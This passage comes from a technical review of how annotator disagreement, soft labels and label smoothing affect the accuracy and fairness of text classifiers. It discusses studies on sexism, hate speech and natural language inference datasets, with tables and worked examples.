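which is 0 for a unanimous item and 1 for an even split between two classes. The correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the human votes was 0.643 with soft labels and 0.487 with majority labels. With smoothing, it ranged from 0.446 to 0.489. No amount of smoothing improved noticeably on majority vote, because smoothing gives a model no information about which items are contested.

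The next table divides the test items into thirds by how much people disagreed. It shows the KL divergence between the vote shares and the model's predictions, which is zero when they match.

| Training target | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
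| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy label smoothing did better than soft labels on the most contested items, but on the clearest items it was more than twice as far from the annotators' votes as soft labels were. Soft labels did better than majority-vote labels at every level of disagreement.

This result held up in further tests. When Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20, soft labels reached an entropy correlation of 0.577, compared with at most 0.417 for smoothing. The difference was even bigger with a larger model. Adjusting the smoothed models' confidence after training barely helped, because it meant dividing all their raw scores by one number, which also treats every item alike.

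Most datasets have far fewer than 100 votes per item, but even a few votes help. In a separate experiment, Kohli trained on random samples of the votes. Three votes per item gave an entropy correlation of 0.569 and five gave 0.588. Both were well above anything smoothing achieved, even though the smoothed targets started from the majority of all 100 votes. On a dataset about the safety of AI conversations, three votes per item raised the correlation from 0.440 to 0.645.

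But these results also support the sceptic. Averaged over all items, the best smoothing setting reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, and soft labels reduced it to 0.136. Smoothing therefore achieved more than half of the improvement without training on minority labels. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's tests on images, smoothing achieved just under half of the improvement on a similar measure. Soft F1 also compares predictions with vote shares, so it's plausible that a substantial part of any soft-F1 gain comes from softness alone.

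*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports signs of both effects in image classifiers. Soft labels slightly lowered average confidence, as smoothing would, but a preliminary look at individual images suggested that they lowered it especially on ambiguous ones.

Kohli's experiment measures disagreement rather than fairness, and its sentence pairs aren't sorted by social group. A model could predict exactly which texts divide people and still serve one group badly. The extra information in soft labels can improve fairness only if it helps more with texts from the worse-served groups than with other texts.

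### Confidence and decisions

Softness and dissent should affect a model's decisions differently. Take a task with two labels, and let $P$ be the probability, given a post's wording, that most annotators would call it offensive. A model that has learned the majority labels as well as the wording allows will predict $P$. With smoothing, it will predict

$$(1-\alpha)P+\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

which is above 0.5 exactly when $P$ is. Smoothing makes this ideal model less confident but never changes which posts it flags.

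Soft labels can change a model's decisions. Suppose three people label each of a set of similarly worded posts. They vote unanimously that 40% of the posts are offensive and two to one that the rest are harmless. A model trained on majority labels predicts 0.4 and leaves the posts up. A model trained on soft labels predicts the average share of "offensive" votes, $0.4\times1+0.6\times\tfrac13=0.6$, and flags them.

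Smoothing can change how well a real model learns, but in Kohli's tests accuracy with smoothing stayed between 76.2% and 77.5%, compared with 76.9% for majority vote. So if minority labels raised recall for a badly served group, smoothing would be an unlikely explanation. A gain in soft F1, like the legal study's, is more ambiguous because it can come entirely from changes in confidence. Someone could check this without training anything by turning that study's released test predictions into yes-or-no decisions and recalculating fairness.

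On HateXplain, soft labels changed the models' confidence but barely changed their decisions. Muhumuza and colleagues tested their three models on 1,892 posts, about half of them contested. They also looked at the 43% of contested posts that were boundary posts, on which every annotator chose "hateful" or "offensive" but they disagreed on which.

| Measure | Majority vote | Soft labels | Annotator heads |
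|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, contested posts with an "offensive" majority | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

As the sceptic would expect, soft labels lowered the model's confidence in its mistakes without significantly changing its accuracy on any kind of contested post. Lower confidence is still useful if a moderator reviews the uncertain cases, but on its own it doesn't stop a model from making the wrong decision about a group's posts.

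The annotator heads had the lowest confidence and the lowest accuracy on contested posts. Both may be partly due to the averaging, which covered all 106 heads, including those of annotators who had never seen the post. Suppose 26 heads put the probability of "hateful" at 0.9 and the other 80 put it at 0.2. The average is 0.37, so the model predicts "not hateful", in line with the larger group, and the smaller group only lowers its confidence. Averaging would also lower confidence if the heads disagreed because they were badly trained, and some had as few as 50 training posts.

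The accuracy figures also don't measure whether the models learned the dissenters' views, because the researchers scored every prediction against the majority label. A prediction that matched a well-informed dissenter's label instead would be marked wrong. But this probably doesn't explain the heads' lower accuracy, since their predictions matched dissenters' labels barely more often than the majority-vote model's did. The study didn't compare accuracy between the groups that the posts target.

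Muhumuza and colleagues did find some evidence that the dissent was meaningful. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the researchers measured the overlap between two people's highlights as the number of words both had marked divided by the number either had marked. When two annotators gave a boundary post different labels, the overlap was at least 0.3 in 73% of cases and at least 0.5 in 58%. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, not a significant difference.

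The researchers conclude that annotators were mostly reading the same content and drawing the line between offence and hatred in different places. This makes inattentive reading a less likely cause of the disagreement, though even a careless reader will probably highlight a single obvious slur. Someone who highlights the slur correctly can also still misunderstand the definitions or click the wrong button.

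### What a model can infer without seeing the votes

A model trained only on majority labels tends to be less confident about texts that annotators disagree on. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained such models on three toxicity datasets and tracked the probability each model gave the majority label throughout training. This confidence correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 with the share of annotators who had chosen that label. Contested texts often resemble texts with the opposite label, which makes them harder to learn.

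Anand and colleagues also trained a per-annotator model. Overall, it was less confident in minority labels than in majority labels. But on texts where the majority-vote model had given the majority label a probability below 0.5, the per-annotator model was more confident in the minority label. The researchers think this suggests the per-annotator model learned something valuable from the votes that majority voting discards.

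The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Two of the three datasets have only two labels, so a model that gives the majority label less than 0.5 must favour the minority label. The majority-vote model therefore also favoured the minority label on these texts, although it was never trained on the dissenting votes. One example is the tweet "START PUNCHING BACK !!!", which most annotators called offensive. Both models may have favoured "not offensive" because the tweet's wording resembles that of tweets with that label. A fairer test would choose the contested texts without using either model's predictions.

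### When there are only three votes

With three votes per text, soft labels can behave much like smoothing. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two language models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using majority votes, soft labels or annotator heads. They tested the models on Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments, separately and combined. None of the 16 comparisons with majority vote showed a clear change in Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments.

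Comparing results by level of annotator agreement is more informative. These models, when trained on majority votes, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a prompted commercial model, were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. Soft labels moved the trained models closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but further from them on unanimous comments in six of eight.

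Bazaid and Zubiaga note that this pattern is consistent with a general shift in predictions towards the middle. If a model's prediction moves from 0.95 to 0.85, it gets closer to a two-to-one vote and further from a unanimous one. Label smoothing would have the same effect, but the researchers didn't include it in their comparison.

The soft-label models learned a little about which comments were contested. Given a random contested comment and a random unanimous one, they were less certain about the contested one 60 to 66% of the time, compared with 58 to 65% for models trained on the majority vote. Chance is 50%. Soft labels did better in seven of eight cases, but never by more than 4 percentage points. A simple word-count model scored 59 to 60%.

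A prediction that moves away from a unanimous vote can still be more accurate. If a fifth of Egyptians would call a comment sexist, three randomly chosen Egyptian annotators will all call it "not sexist" about 51% of the time. A model that predicts 0.2 for this comment is further from the three votes than one that predicts 0, but it matches the share of Egyptians who would call the comment sexist. This may partly explain why soft labels improved predictions for clear items on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item, but not here. Collecting more votes on a sample of the unanimous comments would show how often a larger group would disagree.

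The researchers didn't test fairness between social groups, but the dialects allow a rough comparison. Averaged over the two language models, the gap in Macro-F1 between the best and worst dialect was 0.022 with majority vote and 0.037 with soft labels. These differences are small, and each dialect had its own models and annotators, so they are weak evidence that soft labels made performance less equal and no evidence that soft labels made it more equal.

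### An early test with annotators' groups

Van Raalte's master's thesis, *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), was an early attempt to connect soft labels with fairness. Van Raalte used the Measuring Hate Speech collection to train a type of neural network that predates today's language models. The test compared groups of annotators, not groups targeted by the posts. For each group, van Raalte divided the rate at which the model predicted hate speech by the rate at which the group had labelled it. A ratio of 1 means that the model flags hate speech as often as the group does.

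| Annotators | Majority vote | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, Black and Latin | 0.70–0.75 | 0.91–0.94 |
| White | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Older women | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Older men | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Younger women | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Younger men | 0.99 | 1.25 |

Van Raalte concludes that soft labels reduced bias against under-represented groups, whose ratios had mostly been below 0.8, a common threshold for discrimination. But every group's ratio rose by roughly a quarter, as would happen if the soft-label model flagged about a quarter more posts for everyone. For younger men, the increase went too far. The ratio for Asian, Black and Latin annotators rose from about 82% of the White ratio to about 86%, a much smaller improvement than the table suggests.

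Average recall rose from 0.51 to 0.59, while accuracy stayed at about 80% and was slightly better with majority vote. The model correctly flagged more posts but was no more accurate overall, so it must also have raised more false alarms. A developer could probably get a similar result by training on majority votes and lowering the probability at which the model flags a post.

Still, smoothing alone doesn't explain these results very well, because it shouldn't make an ideal model flag more posts. Minority votes for "hate speech" on posts that most annotators found harmless could increase flagging, even without helping any particular group. This remains unsettled because the thesis has no smoothing baseline, and its soft-label model also had a different output layer.

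### Shuffling the dissent

A better control than label smoothing would keep the real minority labels but attach them to the wrong texts. The fairness gain should remain if it comes from softer targets, but disappear if it depends on something the dissenters noticed about particular texts.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran a similar test in their image experiments. They shuffled the annotators' vote shares between training images, then trained a model on labels drawn from the shuffled shares. Accuracy fell from 87% to 12%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. But they had shuffled the majority labels along with the dissent, so most pictures of cats no longer had "cat" as their main label. No model could learn from those labels, whether or not the dissent was informative.

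A fair test has to keep each text's majority label. A researcher could group posts by majority label and number of votes, then shuffle the vote shares within each group. A post that four of five people found harmless might swap shares with one that all five found harmless. Both would keep their majority label, and the training data as a whole would be exactly as soft as before.

The legal requests need a slightly different procedure because the lawyers could tick several areas of law for each request. For elder law, the researcher would shuffle the elder law vote shares among all the requests where elder law had no majority. The tick from a lawyer who spotted financial abuse in an older woman's request might then move to a request about a parking fine. Repeating this for every area would leave the majority labels and the number of minority ticks in each area unchanged.

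A useful further test would shuffle the minority labels in two ways, once across all requests and once separately for people inside and outside a group, such as seniors. The separate shuffle would preserve the number of minority elder law labels on seniors' requests, but change which of those requests have them. If the fairness gain survived shuffling across all requests, softness would be enough to explain it. If it survived only the separate shuffle, the model would be learning that seniors often have elder law problems that most lawyers miss, without learning to recognise the individual cases. If it survived neither, the gain would have to depend on information in the minority labels about particular requests.

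## How often minority labels are valid judgements

No one has yet run a shuffling test on real minority labels, so for now the best way to learn about them is to check them one at a time. A label counts as valid here if a careful annotator who understood the task could defend it, even if nobody else agrees. The few checks so far suggest that more than half of minority labels are valid in tasks that leave room for interpretation, but the share depends heavily on who does the checking and how.

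### Sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, much as psychologists treat an answer on a questionnaire. In their model, the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on five things:

$$Y_{ijt}\sim f(\mu_j+\delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt}).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the reading that annotators share. The other four terms can each produce a minority label.

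| Term | Source of the dissent | Example | Is the dissent valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_{ij}$ | This annotator's lasting interpretation of this item | Reading advice on women's dress as sexist when others don't | Yes |
| $\beta_j$ | Difficulty of the item | A sarcastic reply without the post it answers | Sometimes |
| $\rho_i$ | The annotator's general tendency | Calling anything with a swear word offensive | Sometimes |
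| $\sigma_{ijt}$ | The annotator's state at that moment | Clicking the wrong button when tired | No |

A single dissenting label could come from any of these. An expert reviewer can judge whether some reading of the text supports the label, but can't tell a considered judgement from a slip that happens to be defensible. Asking annotators for their reasons helps distinguish the two. Asking them to label the same text again exposes momentary slips, and checking whether they dissent on similar items can reveal a consistent view. NUTMEG, the model that estimates a separate true label for each group, relies on this last kind of evidence.

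### Expert review of disagreements about sexism

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) made an early direct test of whether minority labels are valid, using two English datasets. In the first, five crowd-workers labelled each of about 5,700 tweets, and the researchers derived a label of sexist or not sexist from their responses. In the second, EDOS, three annotators labelled each of 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit and also sorted the sexist posts into eleven categories.

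The researchers drew 100 contested posts at random from each dataset, and one expert judged whether each disagreement was valid or noise. The expert found 69% of the disagreements valid in the tweets and 76% in EDOS. Either figure could be off by about nine percentage points because of sampling error.

One text with a valid minority label reads "That evil woman deserves to be executed by hydrogen bomb." Two annotators saw no sexism in it, and the third labelled it incitement to harm. A text whose minority label was noise begins "Men should go to war and be police officers and women should not". Two annotators labelled it a claim about fixed differences between the sexes, and the third labelled it a backhanded compliment, although it contains no compliment.

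The standard was lenient, because a label counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it. For example, only one annotator labelled the post "Thank God my wife is not like that, this lady is crazy" a "backhanded compliment". The label passed on the grounds that the writer praises one woman by belittling another. The annotator may have reasoned that way, or may have clicked the wrong category. The 69% and 76% figures are therefore better estimates of how many disagreements are defensible than of how many reflect a considered view.

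GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict as the expert on 87% of posts. Two judges who each called the minority label valid on a random 72% of posts would agree on about 60%, so 87% is reasonably good. But GPT-3.5 was asked whether the minority label was valid, and to explain only if it was, which may have encouraged the same leniency.

On EDOS, most of the valid disagreements arose because a post fitted several categories and annotators could choose only one. Two annotators who both see a slur and a threat in a post may record different ones without having different views of sexism. On the tweets, annotators disagreed mainly over compliments, such as comparing women to flowers, and over casual uses of gendered slurs. Those disagreements look more like differences in values.

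### Training on the least-chosen label

Pandya and colleagues also trained models on the label that the fewest annotators chose for each post. Posts on which all annotators agreed kept their label. The table shows F1 scores averaged over classes.

| Task | Model | Majority labels | Least-chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, sexist or not | BERT | 82.6 | 68.7 |
| Tweets, sexist or not | RoBERTa | 84.0 | 67.7 |
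| EDOS, sexist or not | BERT | 79.9 | 72.1 |
| EDOS, sexist or not | RoBERTa | 80.1 | 71.8 |
| EDOS, eleven categories | BERT | 27.7 | 23.9 |
| EDOS, eleven categories | RoBERTa | 26.2 | 22.4 |

The researchers don't state which test labels each score uses. They list the share of each class in the test set separately for each way of combining the votes, which implies that they tested each model on its own kind of label. If so, the fall from 82.6 to 68.7 shows that the least-chosen labels were harder to predict, and doesn't measure how much less the model agreed with the majority.

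Noise would make them harder to predict, but so would the rule itself. All five annotators agreed on 66% of the tweets, and the rule reverses the majority's answer on the rest. The researchers' figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| Votes for "sexist" | Share of tweets | Majority label | Least-chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Not sexist | Not sexist |
| 1 or 2 | 18% | Not sexist | Sexist |
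| 3 or 4 | 16% | Sexist | Not sexist |
| 5 | 16% | Sexist | Sexist |

As more annotators label a tweet sexist, the least-chosen label switches from "not sexist" to "sexist", back to "not sexist", and then to "sexist" again. A model that can only roughly estimate how sexist a tweet looks would have difficulty learning this pattern. The easiest approximation is to flag every tweet with at least one "sexist" vote, or about 50% of them. When trained on the least-chosen labels, RoBERTa classified 49% of tweets as sexist, compared with 28% after majority-vote training. For BERT, the share rose from 31% to 43%.

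The researchers interpret the increase as the model amplifying a bias in its labels. I think the switching pattern is a more likely cause, because the dissenters barely leaned towards "sexist". In 18% of cases they called a tweet sexist when the majority did not, and in 16% they did the reverse.

Pandya and colleagues report that minority labels in EDOS better captured five rarer categories they consider more harmful: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescension and support for mistreating individual women. These categories made up 26% of the least-chosen labels and 11% of the majority labels. Their class shares for the test data show a smaller gap, at about 22% and at least 16% respectively.

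Neither gap is good evidence that the minority labels are valid, because random errors would also make rare categories look more common. If such errors were spread evenly across the eleven categories, 45% of them would fall in these five.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators check each other's labels and their own. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI afresh as "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

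The annotators rejected 221 of their own 1,933 labels, or 11%. The researchers count a label as an error for a sentence pair if everyone who chose it later rejected their own reason for it. Counting each label once per pair, 129 of the 878 labels on the 500 pairs were errors, or 15%.

One pair of sentences shows how a label chosen by only one annotator can be valid. The first sentence says that Tommy "brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the second says that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators thought the second followed from the first. One of them also chose "neither", because "his" might refer to another man. Two colleagues who hadn't chosen that label accepted it after reading the reason. In another pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought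 the second followed, but on review that annotator and all the others rejected the label.

The 15% error rate covers popular labels as well as minority ones. The researchers also ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, and 42 of the top 100 were errors. Those 100 were almost certainly all lone labels, meaning only one annotator had chosen them, so annotators stood by about 58% of their lone labels when they reconsidered them. The rule makes lone labels easier to reject, since only one person has to change their mind. But annotators rejected only 11% of their labels overall, far below 42%, so lone labels really were less reliable.

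The 58% is also far above the 16% in the earlier worked example with group M, where annotators made mistakes 10% of the time. This is partly because ChaosNLI uses sentence pairs selected for disagreement. A developer who samples ordinary texts should expect a lower share of valid minority labels.

The error rate also depends on who judges the labels. It rises from 15% to 27% if a label is valid only when at least two of the other three annotators accept one of its reasons. Like majority voting, this kind of peer review can reject a minority reading because the other annotators don't share it. It also wasn't much better than counting votes at finding the errors that annotators admitted to. Of the 100 labels with the least peer support, 47 were such errors.

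Annotators' reasons can also reveal disagreement that their labels don't show. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) found that annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of the data. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators chose a single label in 83% of responses in the same collection. Most people were fairly sure of their answer, so much of the variation came from people disagreeing with each other.

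If the labels that annotators reject are errors, removing them from the training data should improve the model. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested this on VariErr by comparing models' predictions with the crowd's votes on other ChaosNLI pairs. Removing the rejected labels made the match worse, raising the KL divergence from 0.167 to 0.247 for RoBERTa and from 0.170 to 0.251 for BERT.

One interpretation is that some labels the annotators retracted were readings that other people share. But removing labels also makes the training targets more concentrated, which could worsen the match even if every removed label was a mistake. Removing the same number of labels at random would help separate the two effects.

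Zuo and colleagues also had four language models decide which labels to remove. F1 then rose in all 24 comparisons, but the match with the crowd's full distribution of votes improved in only one. The researchers warn that checking labels with language models could marginalise minority perspectives. A developer who wants to keep valid minority labels should probably have a person review the labels a model rejects.

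### Asking the same annotator again

An easier check is to show annotators some of the same texts twice. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study of sexism in Arabic comments, annotators who relabelled 96 comments changed their earlier label 6.6% of the time. Across the whole dataset, annotators split two to one on 34.1% of comments. Two of the three pairs in such a split disagree, so two annotators of the same comment disagreed about 22.7% of the time on average.

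These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement was lasting. Suppose annotator $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of calling a given comment sexist on any occasion. Then two annotators disagree with probability

$$q_i(1-q_i)+q_j(1-q_j)+(q_i-q_j)^2.$$

The first two terms add up to the average rate at which the two contradict themselves, and the last term comes from lasting differences between them. Subtracting the 6.6% self-contradiction rate from the 22.7% disagreement rate leaves 16.1 percentage points, so about 71% of the disagreement came from lasting differences.

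The true share may be somewhat lower, because annotators who remember a comment will tend to repeat their first answer. A lasting difference can also come from a misunderstanding, though these annotators averaged 98.3% on hidden test comments with clear answers. Some of the difference comes from how strict each annotator is. The three Moroccan annotators labelled between 33% and 55% of comments sexist. A strict annotator's dissent may be sincere, but it is weak evidence about any particular comment.

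Asking annotators to label a text again is a less reliable way to find mistakes when the text supports many readings. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed many of the labels. Chance-corrected agreement on labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the labelling scheme. Shvets regards the changes as differences in interpretation. One reader and three texts are weak evidence, but they suggest that a changed label isn't always a corrected mistake.

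### Checking whether dissent has a pattern

Chew and colleagues propose a test of whether annotators are measuring one shared truth or several. It uses second-round judgements like VariErr's to estimate how much of the variation in acceptance comes from the item, the person who wrote the label, the person judging it, and the pairing of those two people. Most of the variation should come from hard items if there is one truth, but if there are several, some pairs of annotators should consistently accept each other's reasoning more than other pairs do.

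| Source of variation on VariErr | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who judged the label | 1.16 |
| Which item it was | 0.94 |
| Which pair of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the view with several truths better, which seems too strong. In their ideal case for several truths, the variances for writers and pairs are much larger than the variance for items, but in VariErr they are much smaller. The largest variance is for judges, which could mean that some judges were harder to satisfy. The pairs also include annotators judging their own labels, so part of the pair effect may come from people recognising or favouring their own reasoning.

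Consistent pairs can have other causes, such as a shared shortcut or the same training, and with only four annotators it is hard to tell these apart. *Who and What?* (2026), a different analysis of annotators and texts, concludes that much label variation may come from how individuals react to particular items, more than from annotator characteristics or the items alone. If so, valid dissent may be hard to recognise from a pattern, because an annotator may not dissent in the same way on other texts.

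### Training on unfiltered disagreement

The next step would be to train one model on valid dissent and another on mistakes. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, come close to training the first. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. At least three annotators read each of 1,482 tweets about Covid or immigration and, if they found an enthymeme, wrote out the whole argument, including the missing part.

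The researchers distinguish inconsistency, which comes from the difficulty of the task, from genuine disagreement about what a writer implied. One tweet sarcastically lists the "choices" open to people who refuse a vaccine. One annotator took it to imply that there is no real choice, and two found no implied argument. The researchers consider this genuine disagreement because nothing in the text settles which reading is right.

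But they trained the model without using this distinction, applying Dawid and Skene's method to turn all the labels, including mistakes, into probabilities. Using these probabilities instead of majority vote raised the F1 score averaged over classes from 0.647 to 0.676 on 149 test tweets, and recall for enthymemes from 0.61 to 0.71. They suggest that the model learned from borderline cases that majority vote suppresses.

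The gain in recall is small and may be due to chance. The reported scores correspond to finding 36 of 51 enthymemes instead of 31. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, recall fell from 0.67 to 0.65, while the averaged F1 score again rose by about 0.02. The researchers changed the loss function along with the labels, and they describe the results as preliminary. Because Dawid and Skene's method assumes one true label per tweet, its probabilities don't preserve each annotator's view.

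### Which tasks and annotators produce valid dissent

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) divide labelling tasks into three types. The first involves facts anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, and a dissenting label is nearly always a mistake. The second, which includes describing what an image shows, has clear definitions but some ambiguous cases. The third, which includes recognising sexist or political language, requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll expect the most meaningful disagreement in this third type, but stress that it is always mixed with noise.

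The evidence broadly supports this ordering. When researchers checked dissenting judgements about sexism and inference, they found most of them defensible, and Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed about hate speech had often highlighted the same words. But researchers have rarely run the same check on different types of task, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the annotators.

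How often minority labels are valid probably depends a lot on the annotators. The Arabic study used nine people chosen after three pilot rounds, and VariErr used trained linguists. Anonymous crowds can be much worse, since some include many spammers. Tiredness matters too, as Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators reported that their work got noticeably worse after two hours a day. Their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches with the same guidelines, depending mostly on who was in the team.

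High agreement doesn't guarantee valid labels. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced consistent labels but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama. A developer who makes the instructions stricter until all annotators agree may remove valid judgements along with the mistakes.

Two-round review took VariErr's annotators about 41 hours each, or roughly 20 minutes of paid work per sentence pair, so most developers could afford it only for a sample. To learn about fairness, they should sample minority labels separately for texts from different groups, which none of these studies did. If 70% of minority labels were valid on requests from seniors but only 30% on other people's, majority vote would discard more useful information about seniors' requests, even if the overall rate looked unremarkable. The Australian legal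 requests would be a good place to start, because the lawyers already highlighted the passages behind each area of law they ticked. Where only one lawyer ticked an area, a second could read those passages and judge whether the label was justified.

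## What the accuracy loss and the fairness gain are measured against

Even if most minority labels were valid, a model that learned from them might agree less often with the majority vote. This would make the model less accurate only if the majority vote is the right standard for contested texts. The fairness gain also depends on the standard used. A fairness score can rise without the model serving any group better, and some scores measure fairness to annotators rather than to the people a text is about.

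### Why agreement with the majority falls

The temperature formula gives minority labels more weight, but it raises every vote count for a comment to the same positive power, so the label with the most votes always keeps the most weight. One "offensive" vote out of five gets a weight of 0.33 at a temperature of 2 and just under 0.50 at a temperature of 100. A model that learned every comment's target exactly would therefore make the same decisions as the majority.

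Real models can't distinguish every comment from every other. When a model can't distinguish several comments, its best prediction for each is their average target. Suppose ten comments have similar wording and five annotators label each. Three of the comments get five "offensive" labels each, and the other seven get one each.

| Training target | Average target for "offensive" | Decision on all ten | Matches the majority | Matches individual votes |
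|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.30 | Leave up | 7 of 10 | 28 of 50 |
| Soft labels, temperature 1 | 0.44 | Leave up | 7 of 10 | 28 of 50 |
| Soft labels, temperature 2 | 0.53 | Flag | 3 of 10 | 22 of 50 |

The decision flips at a temperature of about 1.5. Agreement with the majority then drops from 70% to 30%, but agreement with individual votes drops only from 56% to 44%.

At a temperature of 1, the average target is the share of all 50 votes for "offensive", so the model makes the decision that most of the votes support. This can also lower its agreement with the majority on each post. In the earlier example with three votes per post, soft labels made the model flag every post, which lowered its agreement with the majority from 60% to 40% but raised its agreement with individual votes from 40% to 60%. A developer who measures agreement with individual votes would call that an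 improvement. A temperature of 2 has no similar defence in the ten-comment example, because the model goes against most of the votes as well as most of the majorities.

Flagging all ten comments helps the people insulted by the three that everyone found offensive, which the other two models leave up, but it harms the writers of the other seven. If the comments are similar because they all mention disabled people, recall for that group rises from 0 to 1, and the equal opportunity gap may close. If they are similar because they are all written in the same dialect, its speakers have seven harmless comments flagged, which a fairness score based on recall doesn't measure.

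The loss also depends on how good the model is, and may shrink with a better one. A model that could distinguish the three offensive comments from the other seven would flag only those three, even at a temperature of 2. Kurniawan and colleagues don't report the drop in agreement with the majority for the legal requests, because their performance score compares predictions with vote shares.

### What majority labels hide

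Accuracy against the majority vote treats a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote as equally certain. Suppose 40% of people would call a comment offensive. A random panel of five will have an "offensive" majority about 32% of the time, so two such panels will reach different majorities about 43% of the time. On comments like this, a model's score depends a lot on who happened to be on the panel.

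In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), some of whom later built the jury system, tried to measure how much disagreement these scores hide. They wanted to know how many annotators would agree with each of a model's decisions, leaving aside slips and passing changes of mind, so they defined an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers.

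They estimated how often labels aren't primary from items that people had labelled twice. Let $f$ be the probability that a label isn't primary. With two possible labels, a person's two answers differ with probability $r=2f(1-f)$, so

$$f=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

Among comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes $f$ about 0.18. If a share $p$ of the annotators chose a label, the estimated share for whom it is primary is

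$$p^*=\frac{\max(p-f,\,0)}{1-2f}.$$

A split of six to four then becomes about 65% to 35%. The method falls between the two main views of dissent. It keeps every vote if annotators never contradict themselves, and it gives the same answer as majority vote if $f$ is at least as large as the minority's share. At $f=0.12$, the average for this dataset, one dissenter among five annotators counts for about 10% of the total instead of 20%.

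The dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments, most with four to ten ratings. Gordon's team first scored a hypothetical model that always predicts the majority label, and so gets a perfect score on any conventional test. Against primary labels, which are people's settled judgements, its precision was 0.77 and its recall only 0.49. So about half of the settled judgements that a comment was toxic were minority labels, on comments that most annotators found acceptable.

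The researchers then tested a real model with a popular design. Its recall fell from 0.83 against majority labels to 0.50 against primary labels. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks toxic comments above others, fell from 0.97 to 0.73, about the same as the imaginary model's. Predicting the majority better would therefore have barely raised its AUC against primary labels.

The size of the correction is uncertain. When the team estimated $f$ from patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels, the imaginary model's recall was 0.62. They also tested the method on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times. It closed only 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy against those annotators' most frequent answers.

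Majority vote may still be the right target despite these results, because if a system must give everyone the same decision, no other decision can agree with more annotators. Even the imaginary model agreed with only 63% of primary labels on the credibility of news articles, compared with 99.7% on which sense of a word a writer meant. Training on minority labels can't remove that limit, but it can help a model that pools similar comments satisfy more people, or change which people it satisfies. We can't use an accuracy score to decide which people it should satisfy, because that is a choice about whose judgement matters.

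### How rankings change when votes count

Researchers may prefer different models if they score them against the full set of votes instead of the majority label. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) describes one test of this, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets. Six crowd-workers, selected to vary in age and gender, labelled each tweet. The organisers scored yes-or-no answers against the majority label ("hard" evaluation) and probabilities against the vote shares ("soft" evaluation). They also scored the yes-or-no answers against the vote shares. The table shows how four of the systems ranked.

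| System | Yes-or-no answers, majority labels | Yes-or-no answers, vote shares | Probabilities, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario_3 | 1st | 1st | 16th |
| CIC-SDS.KN_2 | 6th | 6th | 5th |
| SINAI_3 | 11th | 10th | 1st |
| CLassifiers_3 | 18th | 19th | 2nd |

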